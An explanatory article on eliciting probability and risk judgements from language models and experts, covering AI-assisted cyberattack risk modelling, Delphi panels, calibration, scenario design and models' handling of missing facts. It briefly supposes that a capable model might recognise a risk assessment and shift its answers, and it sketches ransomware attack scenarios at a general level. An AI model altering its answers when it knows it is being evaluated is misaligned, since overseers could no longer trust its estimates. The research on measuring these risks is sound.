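# The reliability of language models' judgements on hypothetical scenarios

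## What it means to ask a language model for a judgement on a scenario

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large collections of writing to generate text. People use such models to judge situations that have not happened. They give the model a written description of the situation, called a *scenario*, and ask how likely an outcome is, how much harm would follow, what an AI system could do in that situation, or which verdict the facts support. For example, AI risk analysts ask how likely an attack is to succeed, and legal researchers ask whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit. An *elicitation* is a planned procedure for obtaining such a judgement and its uncertainty from a person or a model. The best-known procedures are older than language models and were designed for human experts.

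In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity specialists how likely a criminal group using an AI system would be to build working malware if a certain task were the hardest one the system could solve. In their scenario, the group sends targeted phishing messages to get into the systems of a large American company, installs malware there, and then steals data or money or collects a ransom. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team had needed. They chose five, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours, and asked for a probability at each level. They also gave the specialists a *baseline* of 25%, the group's chance of success without a language model. Whatever the AI system adds to that figure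 is its *uplift*. The baseline was itself a judgement, made by professional forecasters in another study.

The question's conditions are that the group can already use the system, either because it has bypassed the safeguards or because it holds a copy of the model, and that its phishing has already worked. In a later paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) also defined "can solve" as succeeding on the exercise more than nine times out of ten, doing as well on easier ones, and mostly failing on harder ones.

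An answer to the malware question is a *capability judgement*, since it concerns what people could do with an AI system's help. A *risk judgement* concerns how likely a harm is or how large it would be, and analysts build risk judgements partly out of capability judgements. For this scenario the expected damage in a year is roughly

$$D = N \times a \times p_{\text{access}} \times p_{\text{malware}} \times p_{\text{objectives}} \times L$$

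where $N$ is the number of criminal groups, $a$ the attempts each makes in a year, $L$ the loss from one successful attack, and each $p$ the chance of completing a step given that the earlier steps succeeded. If a specialist raises $p_{\text{malware}}$ from 0.25 to 0.50 and leaves the rest alone, $D$ doubles. An error in that one judgement goes into the total at full size.

### Three kinds of answer

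The malware probability is an *unobservable quantity*, meaning no single event can confirm or refute it. Nobody can measure it by sending the same criminals against the same company a thousand times, 500 with the AI system and 500 without, and counting the successes.

Other questions look similar but have answers that somebody can check. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) took published success rates for 20 AI agents on Cybench, hid one agent's rate, and asked language models to estimate it from the other rates and a description of the agents. The estimate could then be checked against the published rate. Forecasts of dated events can also be checked, but only after the date has passed. For example, somebody can check in January whether a named company reported a breach before the end of the year.

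A verdict on a set of facts is different again, because it is judged against a rule. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) uses unemployment insurance in Colorado as its example. A worker dismissed for misconduct can lose her benefit only if her conduct meets the statutory definition, which depends on how serious it was, what she intended and what the employer's policies were. Files are routinely incomplete. Claimants do not know which facts matter in law, employers write "misconduct" and give no detail, and the two accounts conflict on the point that decides the case. If intent decides the case and the file contains nothing about it, the right response is to ask for more information. Declining to give a verdict because the facts do not settle it is called *abstention*, and here it can be the correct answer. In the malware question, by contrast, the specialists had to give an estimate however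 thin the evidence was, but could express their doubt by giving a wide range.

Lorenz and Fritz distinguish estimating an unobservable quantity from forecasting. The distinction needs some defence, because a single outcome can't refute a probability of either kind. If the estimated success rate is 30% and a real criminal group then builds its malware, the true rate could still be 30%, or it could be 10% or 80%. Likewise, one wet day doesn't refute a 30% forecast of rain. Weather forecasters can still test their forecasts by collecting hundreds of them and scoring each against that day's weather. The malware estimate can't be tested this way because it is a rate under stipulated conditions, and real attacks aren't labelled with the conditions they met. Investigators seldom know the hardest exercise that the attackers' AI system could solve, or how many similar groups tried and failed. Changing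 the assumptions, for example to a better defended company or a less skilled group, also produces a new quantity that is equally impossible to look up.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report that draws on a workshop of 22 specialists, describes the same difficulty for whole models of risk. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but catastrophes involving AI have not happened, and waiting for them in order to test a risk model would defeat its purpose. Even the records of lesser incidents are poor, since the usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not note whether AI played a part. A baseline is also becoming harder to establish, because as attackers use AI in their ordinary work, fewer attacks remain that show what they could do without it. Experimenters can still measure parts of the problem, for example by giving novices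 a hacking challenge with and without an AI model and comparing the results, but this tests only one step in the risk model and leaves the others to judgement.

### Reliability, validity and calibration

*Reliability* is how far an answer stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. *Validity* is how far it tracks the thing it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on the use of language models as judges, connects the two ideas with two sorts of error. Random error makes repeated answers differ from one another and lowers reliability. Systematic error pushes all of them the same way and lowers validity. In symbols, the answer on run $i$ is

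$$x_i = \theta + b + e_i$$

with $\theta$ the true value, $b$ the systematic error and $e_i$ the random error of that run.

Suppose the true chance of building the malware is 30%, and an analyst who cannot know this asks a model twenty times and gets 60% every time. The random error is zero, but the systematic error is 30 percentage points, and more runs would not reduce it. If the answers had instead ranged from 10% to 50% with an average of 30%, any single answer would have been a poor guide, but averaging them would have helped. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the textbook rule from psychology that high reliability is necessary but not sufficient for high validity.

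Models can also give consistent but wrong answers outside thought experiments. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports a test in which three language models had to pick out genes that passed a statistical threshold. Given the same input, the models typically returned identical lists on every run. The researchers compared these lists with the output of DESeq2, a standard statistical program for this task, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one. Some of the stable lists scored zero because they were empty or contained only genes that DESeq2 had not selected.

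Agreement between different models has the same weakness. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), on measuring political positions with a panel of models, notes that models with overlapping training data give correlated readings, so agreement among nine of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent raters. No statistic that uses only the models' answers can distinguish a panel that is right from one that shares an error. That requires outside evidence, such as cited documents or scores from people.

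A judgement about an unobservable quantity cannot be checked against the true value. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) instead borrows a method from economists who ask people what they would pay for things that have no market price. These economists test whether the answers behave as theory requires. For instance, support for a public measure should not rise as the tax that funds it rises. Failing such a test is a reason to doubt the answers. Passing is necessary but does not show that the answers are correct, and a model whose training text included the economists' own papers may have learned which answers pass.

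*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20%, about a fifth happen. A common summary is the expected calibration error. The analyst sorts the answers into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average probability $\bar p_b$ and the fraction of events that occurred $f_b$, and weights each gap by the share of answers in the bin:

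$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar p_b - f_b \rvert$$

Suppose a forecaster gives each of fifty events a 20% chance, and ten happen, then gives each of another fifty an 80% chance, and thirty happen. The forecasts match the observed rate in the first group and are 20 points too high in the second, so the average calibration error is 10 points. A low error doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which events will happen. Forty of these hundred events happened, so a forecaster who said 40% every time would have had an error of zero.

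Checking calibration also requires recorded outcomes, and the malware question has none. Lorenz and Fritz therefore ask for calibration on similar questions with known answers, such as the hidden success rates on Cybench. How much this shows about the unobservable quantity depends on how similar the two are, and an agent's score on a fixed set of exercises is much easier to define and measure than a criminal group's success against a defended company.

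### The Delphi method

Long before language models, analysts asked panels of experts to estimate quantities that nobody could measure. The best-known way of doing this is the *Delphi method*, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked for the Air Force, developed in the early 1950s. The first study used a hypothetical scenario in which experts took the position of a Soviet planner choosing targets in American industry, and estimated how many atomic bombs would cut munitions output by a set amount (Skulmoski et al., 2007). The panel had seven members: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and further rounds of questionnaires narrowed the range to between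 167 and 360. RAND kept the study secret for about ten years before Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described it publicly in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*.

Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, illustrates the procedure with the date of the first crewed landing on Mars. The organisers recruit people with relevant knowledge, usually 15 to 35 of them, and promise to keep their answers anonymous. In the first questionnaire, each member names a date. In the second, they all see the range of dates, and those at the extremes reconsider and give their reasons. The organisers send everyone a summary of these reasons, and in the third round members can revise their estimates or rebut the reasons. A fourth round repeats this with the new arguments. The organisers report the median of the final estimates as the panel's answer, along with the spread. They use the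 median because a single extreme estimate can shift the mean a lot.

Answers are anonymous to avoid three problems with meetings that Dalkey (1969) lists in *The Delphi Method*: the person who talks most sways the group whether or not they know the most, much of the talk serves interests other than solving the problem, and members bend towards the majority. His team ran ten experiments in which university students answered about 350 almanac questions whose answers the experimenters knew. More often than not, open discussion made the group's estimates less accurate, while anonymous feedback made them more accurate. Dalkey also measured reliability, which he likened to the reproducibility of an experiment, by correlating the median answers of randomly drawn pairs of groups. The correlation rose with group size.

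Almanac questions have known answers, however, and the result may not hold for questions that have none. Gordon cites a critic, Fred Woudenberg, who found Delphi no more accurate than other methods and attributed its consensus to pressure on members with extreme views. Gordon grants that a panel is probably no more accurate than any other expert, and that its results do not predict what a second panel would say. He claims only that Delphi produces an orderly record of opinions and of the reasons for disagreement. If a model's answers match a Delphi panel's, they match careful opinion, which may be wrong.

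The method is also slow and expensive. Gordon estimates that one round can easily take three weeks and a three-round study at least three to four months, and some members always drop out. Lorenz and Fritz add that specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour, and that an American assessment of five nuclear power plants, published in 1990, involved several hundred experts and took several years. There is rarely money to reconvene the panel when the evidence changes.

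For the malware question, Murray and colleagues used a quicker version called the IDEA protocol, a variant of Delphi in which experts estimate alone, discuss, and estimate again. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguity and share evidence, and the experts don't need to reach consensus. Five exercises of fifteen minutes each fitted into a two-hour online workshop. Even so, of the twenty specialists invited, eleven accepted and seven answered every question. This covered only one step of one scenario, and a full risk model often has tens of such quantities, each estimated at about five levels of AI capability. Thirty quantities would mean up to 150 estimates per expert, each made twice. The 2025 methodology estimates that a single risk model takes up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field of the attack.

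### Who supplies the estimates

This cost is the main reason for using language models. The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues lists them as one of three possible sources of estimates, after specialists in the field and professional forecasters.

Participants thought that human specialists give the most valid judgements, but specialists are scarce. Even fewer also understand AI development, and participants thought that meaningful estimates require both kinds of knowledge. Specialists also struggle to give an informed judgement when they have no test results or past incidents to start from.

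Forecasters are people with a record of well-calibrated predictions across many subjects. Some participants noted that the best of them can compete with specialists on certain estimation tasks, and recruiting them would ease the shortage. Others doubted that the skill carries over to questions as technical and new as how much a given AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack, and the report does not settle the question.

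A *simulated expert* is a language model instructed to answer as a specialist with a described background, and several of them can form a panel. The arguments for using them are mostly about the drawbacks of the other two sources: too few people, too little overlap between knowledge of AI and knowledge of the risk, and too much expense. Lorenz and Fritz add that an analyst can rerun the whole elicitation whenever a fact or an assumption changes, which is hard to do with a human panel. Some participants objected that the approach is new and lacks empirical validation. The report also raises the concern that using language models to estimate the dangers of language models is circular. A more capable model might recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment, and its answers might shift as a result. Policymakers may also distrust a model's estimate even where it is as accurate as a specialist's.

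Jackson and colleagues favour putting simulated experts through the same structured process as human ones, with specialists overseeing the result. This oversight works only if the specialists can spot a bad estimate. The SaferAI team, which developed the 2025 methodology, tested this once by sending a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review. The team had falsified three of them, along with the written reasoning, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in cybersecurity, the field of risk with the best records.

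## Writing the scenario and the question

The question "How much damage would AI-assisted ransomware do?" could refer to a teenager attacking a school or a government attacking a power company. Two experts who picture different attacks will give different numbers, even if they agree on how much damage each attack would do. To prevent this, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, wrote nine detailed cyberattack scenarios for SaferAI, the organisation behind the malware question. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of them, a ransomware attack on a small company.

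### The parts of a scenario

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues started each scenario with who attacks, whom they attack, and how. Their lists of attackers, targets and attack types gave 560 combinations. The team kept those that were common in the past, realistic, and likely to change with AI, then filled in the details.

| Part | Small-company ransomware scenario |
|---|---|
| Actor | About ten criminals with resources of around $1 million, who attack with ransomware supplied by a larger gang and can write some tools of their own |
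| Target | A company with 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10–50 million |
| Method of attack | Exploit a flaw in a public web application, copy the company's data, encrypt it, and demand a ransom (about $100,000 on average) |
| Defences | Level 1 in every area of a US government scale of security maturity, and level 2 in some |
| Time horizon | One year of attempts and losses |
| Baseline | Attackers with no AI, or with AI too weak to help |
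| Unit | US dollars of economic damage |
| Condition | The attackers have full use of an AI system of a stated ability |

Changing one part of a scenario can change the answer a lot. Another of the nine scenarios has the same attackers and method, but the target is a company with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion, better defences and an average demand of about $1 million. In the team's results, AI greatly increases the number of successful attacks per year on small companies but only modestly increases the number on large ones, so applying the small-company answer to large companies would overstate AI's effect.

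The time horizon consists of the period over which the analyst counts losses and the date at which the scenario is set. SaferAI instructed a language model to assume that the date was June 2025 when answering its questions. Without a date, the model might describe the criminals and defences of whatever period dominates its training text. SaferAI also assumed that defences stay as they are, but companies would respond to a wave of attacks, so this assumption becomes harder to justify as the horizon lengthens.

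"Without AI" also needs a definition, because many criminals already have some access to a chatbot. In the team's baseline, attackers may have an AI system, provided it cannot solve even the easiest test task in the study. Most of the figures behind the baseline cover the two or three years before the study, when few attackers used AI heavily. Respondents can still overlook the baseline. One human expert's estimate for the AI-assisted case was a third of the baseline figure for the same quantity, and the team concluded that the expert had ignored the baseline. Repeating the baseline figure next to each question would be an easy precaution.

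A scenario like this covers thousands of possible attacks, so the writer has to say which statistic the respondent should estimate. SaferAI instructed respondents to estimate the average success rate over attempts that differ in the attackers' skill and the target's defences. At the team's workshop, some experts argued that AI could raise this average by helping weaker groups even if it did nothing for the strongest. Someone who pictured only a strong group would estimate a smaller increase.

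Measuring everything in dollars lets the team compare its nine scenarios, but it leaves out psychological harm, physical injury and death. The result would be of little use to a regulator whose limit is a number of deaths.

### The "hardest task" condition

The last row of the table has to describe an AI system that may not exist yet. As in the malware question, SaferAI describes the system by naming the hardest test task it can solve, where "can solve" again means more than nine times in ten. Respondents should also infer what else such a system could do, beyond the skills the task requires.

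Descriptions of test tasks are often only a sentence or a paragraph long, so when a language model is the respondent, SaferAI first has it analyse the task. The model lists the steps and skills the task requires, other problems that a system at this level could probably solve, and the simplest problems that it probably could not. SaferAI then includes this analysis in a second prompt, along with the scenario, the attack step and the baseline.

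This condition lets analysts prepare estimates before a system exists. When a new one appears, they look up its test results and read off the matching estimate. But real systems don't pass tests in order of difficulty. The team's second set of tasks, BountyBench, consists of real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find, and the team ranked 47 of them from easiest to hardest. The best agent it knew of in 2025, OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, had found five, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. To convert these results to a single level, the team added the ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of ranks starting at 1 whose sum was no more than 113. Since $1 + 2 + \dots + 14 = 105$, it treated the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14. The agent had solved only two of those fourteen, along with three much harder tasks. It was also allowed three tries at each task, a much looser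 standard than nine successes in ten.

Something similar happened with Cybench, the set of hacking-competition tasks used in the malware question. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, solved about 99% of the tasks that the fastest human team had finished in under 21 minutes, half of those that had taken 21 to 90 minutes, and 14% of the rest. Under the nine-in-ten rule, the hardest of the analysts' chosen tasks that it could solve had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes. But for the estimates from language models, the analysts used a 43-minute task, because they assumed that Claude could solve the easier half of the middle group. They therefore applied the simulated experts' answers under a different definition of "can solve" from the one the experts had used.

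The strict definition also leaves out occasional success. A system that solves a hard task one time in five counts as unable to solve it, but a criminal who can retry cheaply and without being noticed might do well with such a system.

Test tasks leave out other things that matter in a real attack. At the workshop, experts said the main barrier to joining a ransomware gang isn't technical. LockBit, for example, had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and better hacking software doesn't help with that. The experts disagreed strongly about whether an AI system that is good at hacking would also help in extracting the ransom. Some thought all of a model's abilities used to rise together, but newer training methods can produce a model that is excellent at programming and writes and negotiates no better than before. Whether an intruder can gain administrator rights also depends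 largely on how the company has configured its systems. The scenario assumes that criminals have full use of the AI system, so the estimates don't reflect how well a developer's safeguards work. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the estimates by the probability that attackers get past the safeguards, but left this factor out because determined attackers could still defeat safeguards in 2025.

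### One broad question or many narrow ones

SaferAI asked its experts about ten quantities instead of asking directly how much damage such attacks would cause in a year. The quantities were the number of criminal groups, the number of attempts each makes, six steps of the attack, the ransom, and the cost of recovery. Each expert estimated all ten at five levels of AI ability, which made 50 estimates per round. The six steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 objectives, such as getting into a network and moving from one machine to another.

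A narrow question is easier to answer because the expert has less to keep in mind. It can also match a particular test of AI ability, and the answers show which step holds attackers back, which helps a company decide where to spend money on security. But Murray and colleagues also acknowledge two drawbacks. An expert asked whether a government's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything they know about such attacks, including methods nobody has listed, and splitting the question into specific methods will miss some of these. Experts may also imagine a different method at each step, so the combined estimate may not describe any attack that could happen.

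They therefore stop splitting a step once an expert can reasonably estimate it, and leave out any step an attack could succeed without. They also avoid counting the same failure twice. For example, if antivirus software catches the malware, that failure already lowers the estimate for running the malware, so a separate step for evading defences would count it again.

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger questioned this approach in a public online discussion with the team. He guessed that experts would do better if the analyst described the AI system to them in full and asked directly for the yearly damage, mainly because the parts affect one another. Very profitable attacks will attract more criminals, and companies that lose a lot of money will improve their defences. Multiplying fixed values leaves out both effects, but an expert estimating the total can allow for them. He also doubted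 that test scores reveal much about the impact of a system such as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026.

A member of the team replied that experts at its workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about, and that a group could agree on them more easily. The team member also cited a standard textbook on eliciting probabilities, which refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which splitting a question improved the estimates, but granted that these studies are old and may not apply to cyberattacks. The team member also granted that the gain from better estimates of the parts could be lost when analysts combine them.

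Roger didn't think ease of agreement was an advantage. He argued that if experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the organisers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the formula themselves. The team member answered that experts may disagree about a total because they have pictured different scenarios. Narrow questions make it easier to tell whether experts have pictured different scenarios or hold different opinions about the same one.

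Neither of them could cite a direct comparison. The team hoped to ask both kinds of question and use the broad answers to correct the narrow ones, but lacked the money and the experts' time, since a single scenario had cost about $10,000 and taken eight weeks. Asking a language model the extra question costs almost nothing, so there is little reason not to. If the direct answer is $50 million a year and the parts multiply to $500 million, the analyst knows there is a problem, but not yet which of the two figures is wrong.

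### How errors compound

Multiplying many estimates can turn small errors into a large one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attack has five steps, and that each succeeds 60% of the time once the previous steps have succeeded. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

$$0.60^5 \approx 0.078$$

If an expert puts every step at 66% instead, the result is

$$0.66^5 \approx 0.125$$

which is about 61% more. A reviewer would probably accept either 60% or 66% for a single step. In general, if every estimate is too high by a proportion $\varepsilon$, the product of $n$ of them is too high by a factor of $(1+\varepsilon)^n$. With an error of 10% per step, ten steps would make the result about 2.6 times too high.

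Independent errors partly cancel, because some estimates are too high and others too low. But errors with a common cause, such as an exaggerated view of what AI can do, push every estimate in the same direction. Adding steps then makes the total less accurate, even if each answer looks reasonable.

Unlike probabilities, the number of criminal groups and the loss per attack are not capped at 1. Estimates of these two quantities are a large part of why human experts and language models reached such different totals for the small-company scenario.

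The wording "once the previous steps have succeeded" matters as much as the numbers. In another invented example, half the companies are so badly defended that each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, and at the other half each succeeds 30% of the time. Averaged over all companies, each step succeeds 60% of the time, and multiplying again gives 0.078. But the true average chance of a complete attack is

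$$\frac{0.90^5 + 0.30^5}{2} \approx 0.296$$

or nearly four times as much. An attacker who has completed the first step is probably inside a badly defended company, so the second step is more likely to succeed than it would be at an average one. The correct answers, each assuming success so far, are 0.60, 0.75, 0.84, 0.88 and 0.89. SaferAI tells its experts to assume that the previous step worked. If the question leaves this out, respondents may give 60% every time, and the total will be far too low even though each answer is right for an average company.

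### What form the answer should take

A single number is the simplest answer to ask for and the easiest to put into a formula, but it doesn't show how much the respondent knows. SaferAI's baseline for one step of the small-company attack, running malicious code on the victim's machines, has a best guess of 50%. SaferAI also gives a range of 20% to 90% and warns that the source material is weak. Without the range, a reader might mistake 50% for a measured rate.

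SaferAI asks respondents for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two bounds. Letting respondents choose their own bounds is meant to reduce overconfidence. SaferAI asks the language model for the same four figures. It also tells the model that it has been overconfident in the past and has it check its estimate before settling on it, for instance by comparing the estimate with the baseline as both a ratio and a difference.

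The bounds can describe either variation between companies or uncertainty about the average. A success rate might vary from 10% to 90% between companies while the average over all companies is known to within a few points. SaferAI wants the uncertainty about the average, and has to state this in its instructions because many people would naturally describe the variation.

Bounds also correct a problem with best guesses. Asked for one figure, experts tend to give the most likely value, which can be far from the average when a few cases are very large. For quantities such as losses, the team fits a curve whose mean is

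$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest values the curve allows and $m$ is the most likely one. If a loss is most likely to be $200,000 but could be anything from $50,000 to $2 million, the mean is $475,000. An analyst who multiplied by the best guess would use less than half the right figure.

A range still doesn't show whether the respondent has evidence against an outcome or merely lacks evidence for it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes asking separately about the evidence for and against an outcome. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. From those three sides you might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, but it could be as low as 1/6, if no unseen side has a star, or as high as 4/6, if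 they all do. He calls the 1/6 *belief*, which is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the 4/6 *plausibility*, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

An answer then has three parts that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen ($C$), certainty that it won't ($N$), and ignorance ($I$). Belief is $C$, plausibility is $1 - N$, and Lohn calculates the ordinary probability as

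$$p = \frac{C}{C + N}$$

Someone who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might mean $C = 0.25$, $N = 0.75$ and no ignorance, or they might mean $C = 0.001$, $N = 0.003$ and almost total ignorance. In the second case, the plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7%, and more research could change the answer completely.

The difference also matters when an analyst combines answers. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against the catastrophe, and their combined belief rises to 32%. If the rest is belief that it won't happen, a standard combination rule gives about 4%. An analyst who had only the 15% and 20% figures couldn't tell which result was right.

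Lohn suggests asking for these ratings as well as a probability. He admits that the rules for combining the ratings can disagree and sometimes produce paradoxes, that people have had less practice giving them, and that they are still attempts to put numbers on things nobody knows. He had not seen anyone apply belief and plausibility to AI risk, so there is no evidence that experts or language models report their ignorance accurately. He also thinks that ordinary probability often works for cyberattacks, which are common enough to provide statistics. For a chain like SaferAI's, a best guess with bounds is more practical because the analyst can carry it through the multiplication. The ratings for and against would be most useful at steps where records are sparse, because the analyst can use them to see where to look for more evidence.

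### Scenarios that have already sorted the facts

The writer of a scenario also chooses which facts to include, which can spare the respondent some of the work of picking out the relevant ones. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in tests of moral judgement. Most of these tests use short stories in which nearly every detail matters. The researchers suspected that such stories make language models look better at moral judgement than they are, because in real life people first have to notice which details matter.

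Two experiments used six models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the models and members of the public responded to 12 stories from published research. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why each mattered, reached a conclusion, and said what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared the responses in pairs and chose the better one on each of these five points.

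The second experiment used 12 new stories from an unpublished collection. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite them to remove morally loaded language. The stories mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. The researchers also added responses from professional philosophers, and a new group of 586 people made the comparisons.

To analyse the choices, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each respondent a score $\beta$. The public's score is set at zero, so the chance that a model's response beats the public's is

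$$P = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + 1}$$

On the published stories, four of the six models were significantly better than the public at identifying what mattered. GPT-4o did best with a score of 0.33 (winning about 58% of comparisons), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14. On the new stories, no model was significantly better, and three were significantly worse: Claude (−0.35, or winning about 41% of comparisons), Gemini (−0.21) and DeepSeek (−0.14). The weakness was mainly in picking out and weighting the relevant facts, since the models did not fall behind in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion.

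The reversal fits the researchers' suspicion but doesn't prove it, because several things changed at once. The models may have seen the published stories in training but couldn't have seen the new ones. The new stories also lacked emotive words that might have pointed to the important facts. The public's responses came from different people in each experiment, and the researchers picked the best of them for each story, so a score of zero may not mean the same thing in both experiments. Philosophers did no better than the public on any point, which raises the question of how well untrained judges could recognise good moral reasoning. A cleaner test would give the same models two versions of each new story, with and without the irrelevant details.

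The result still matters to anyone testing a model for a particular job. In the Colorado unemployment cases, an official might summarise a file as "the worker knew the rule and broke it on purpose". A model that then finds misconduct has applied the law to facts the official had already decided. If the model will receive whole files in use, including payslips, emails and irrelevant complaints, the test should use whole files too.

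For a risk estimate, it makes sense to select the facts first so that every respondent judges the same attack. But all the respondents then depend on the writer's selection. If the writer of the small-company scenario forgot to mention that the company keeps offline backups, every expert and model would estimate the damage without them, and their agreement would not reveal the mistake.

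## What models do when facts are missing

Offline backups are a *material fact* in the ransomware scenario, meaning that whether the company has them should change the answer, because a company with backups can restore its files without paying. A question that lacks a material fact, or that people can read in more than one way, is *underspecified*. Missing facts are harder to notice than ambiguity, because nothing in the question shows that they are missing and the person asking rarely knows that the model needs them. The competing readings of an ambiguous question are all present in its wording, as *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out.

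### Four possible responses

*Learning When Not to Decide*, the study of unemployment insurance in Colorado, includes a case in which an employer permanently cuts a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour, in an area where the same job pays $32 to $38. The worker quits within a week and claims benefits. To qualify, the worker must have objected to the cut, and the cut must have been unreasonable. The description doesn't mention an objection.

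A model could assume that the worker objected and answer "eligible", with or without stating the assumption. It could also ask whether the worker objected, or abstain and list the objection as a missing fact. Leaving the assumption unstated is the most dangerous response, because an official who reads "eligible" can't tell that the verdict depends on an unchecked assumption. Asking only works if somebody is there to reply, so abstaining makes more sense for a batch of a thousand files. The malware question needs a number, so the most useful response is usually an estimate with its assumptions stated.

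When a question leaves out a necessary fact, models often assume one without saying so. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, took 142 factual questions and removed the main thing each one referred to. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They gave both versions to Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super, all of which anyone can download. The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. When they answered, they stated an assumption or mentioned the gap only 5.7% of the time. The error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% on the complete questions to 52.0% on the incomplete ones.

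The wording of the models' wrong answers gave little indication that a question was incomplete. The models used phrases such as "I think" or "might" in 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These were also trivia questions, in which wording such as "this chief" makes the gap obvious, whereas one missing fact in a long scenario is much harder to notice.

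Models gave even fewer warnings when members of the public asked legal questions. *LexPilot* (2026) examined how three models responded when people seeking advice on Chinese civil cases left out essential details. The models told users about the gap only 4.2–7.3% of the time. They predicted the verdict anyway 34.4–41.3% of the time, and another 19.7–32.0% of the time they gave general advice without discussing how the missing details might matter.

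Stating an assumption lets the reader check it, but doesn't make the answer more accurate. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three deep research agents, which are AI systems that search the web and write long reports with citations: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with search tools. They removed details such as the period, the place or the exact technical term from research questions, then scored the reports against what the full question had asked for. Scores fell, often when only one detail was missing. Most often, the agents gave no indication that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on.

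In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports whose agent had not noticed that anything was missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, which would explain the bigger losses. The citations were about as accurate as before, so checking only the citations would not reveal that a report had answered a different question.

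### The unemployment-benefits study

For the Colorado study, published in April 2026, Stanford researchers wrote 250 questions using the state's training materials for the officials who decide claims. In 44% of the questions, the model had all the facts it needed to answer. For the rest, the researchers took complete cases and withheld between one and four critical facts, so the correct answer was "inconclusive". Every system received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance with each question.

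Four systems answered under a standard prompt: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM, a Google tool for asking questions about documents. They did well on cases with complete facts but correctly withheld judgement on an average of only 15% of the cases with missing facts. A system that always answered "inconclusive" would have scored 56% overall, more than any of the four.

| Model and method | Complete cases correct | Incomplete cases correct |
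|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 84% | 8% |
| Gemini 3, standard prompt | 90% | 15% |
| GPT 5.2, standard prompt | 85% | 30% |
| NotebookLM, standard prompt | 90% | 8% |
| Sonnet 4.5, told to hold back | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3, told to hold back | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2, told to hold back | 68% | 90% |
| Sonnet 4.5, checklist method | 89% | 89% |

A case with one fact missing looks almost like a complete case, so the researchers expected it to be the hardest to recognise as incomplete. Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM withheld judgement on only 7% of these cases. With four facts missing, GPT 5.2 withheld judgement on 70%, but nearly all the other results on incomplete cases were below 35%.

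The models also differed in whether they tended to wrongly deny or wrongly approve benefits. Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases (68%), even though none of them contained a fact that would disqualify the worker. It seems to have treated missing evidence of eligibility as evidence of ineligibility. A wrong denial leaves an unemployed worker without income, but a wrong approval also does harm because the agency may later demand the money back.

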